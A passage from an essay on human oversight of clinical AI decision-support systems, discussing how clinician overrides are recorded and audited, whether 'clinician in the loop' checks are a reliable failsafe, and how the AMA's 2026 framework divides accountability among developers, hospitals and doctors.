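Singh and colleagues accept that developers need statistical methods to make such comparisons fair, for example by matching patients with similar risks. Like the analysis behind the AI Clinician, these methods can adjust only for what is in the record.

Changed recommendations can mislead in another way. Singh and colleagues consider them the most informative kind, because a small change suggests the advice was nearly right and shows which way to correct it. But in the simulated sepsis ward, physicians moved their doses about as far towards unsafe advice as towards safe advice. A short course close to PE-TER's full dose may therefore reflect PE-TER's influence on Dr. Parker more than the quality of its advice.

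The system can also stop learning about a treatment. Once it no longer recommends the full dose for patients with an earlier bleed, doctors no longer have that recommendation to override, and a mistaken change could go unnoticed. Singh and colleagues suggest auditing the recommendations a system has stopped making as well as those it still makes.

The proposal comes from the company Altitude and grew out of a single deployment. Tests of its predictions are still under way. It was designed for chronic diseases, where Altitude estimates that one clinician might respond to 10,000 to 15,000 recommendations in six months. Dr. Parker may see only ten patients like this one over several years. For rare, urgent decisions, hospitals should use overrides to find cases for experts to review. If the experts find that the system lacked a relevant fact, developers can add it to the system's inputs without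 deciding whose judgement was better. Developers need stronger evidence, ideally from a randomised trial, to change which treatment the system recommends.

Recording all this also takes time. For a clinician who receives 500 recommendations a week, ten extra seconds of clicking on each would add up to about 83 minutes. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend responses that need only one or two clicks. Written reasons can then be reserved for decisions with serious consequences.

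### The case against relying on the clinician

All these steps depend on a clinician noticing that something is wrong. Toro-Tobon and co-authors argue that "clinician in the loop" oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and is not a reliable failsafe. The approach, which comes from engineering, assumes that people already short of time and attention can detect errors in complex systems while caring for patients.

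Much of the evidence supports them. Clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong advice, and training may not be enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which erroneous advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Yet the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that doctors who use AI feel confident managing its risks.

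Some critics would remove the doctor altogether. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a 2026 *JAMA* article predicting that AI alone will probably outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI at the cognitive parts of medicine. The investor Vinod Khosla and the head of a health AI company, who co-wrote the *JAMA* article, have a commercial interest in that future. The prediction is plausible for some tasks, such as diagnosing ear disease from photographs, but in the sepsis treatment experiment physicians did better than the model's advice alone.

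The best reply to Toro-Tobon is that a check can be worth having even if it is not a failsafe. Dr. Parker can examine the patient and ask about the earlier bleed, which the developer cannot do. A human check can also work well when the rest of the system supports it. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. But the trial was about detection and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

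The clinician can also stay in the loop without answering for everything. In October 2026, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, PE-TER's developer should answer for never testing it on patients with an earlier bleed, the hospital for hiding the inputs or leaving two minutes for the decision, and Dr. Parker for failing to open the record.

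However, the framework is not binding, and California's veto blocked a rule that would have stopped developers from avoiding liability by blaming the clinician. Until the law divides responsibility in this way, Toro-Tobon's criticism remains largely correct about who bears the risk. A developer that relies on clinicians to catch its system's errors should at least have to measure how often clinicians catch them.
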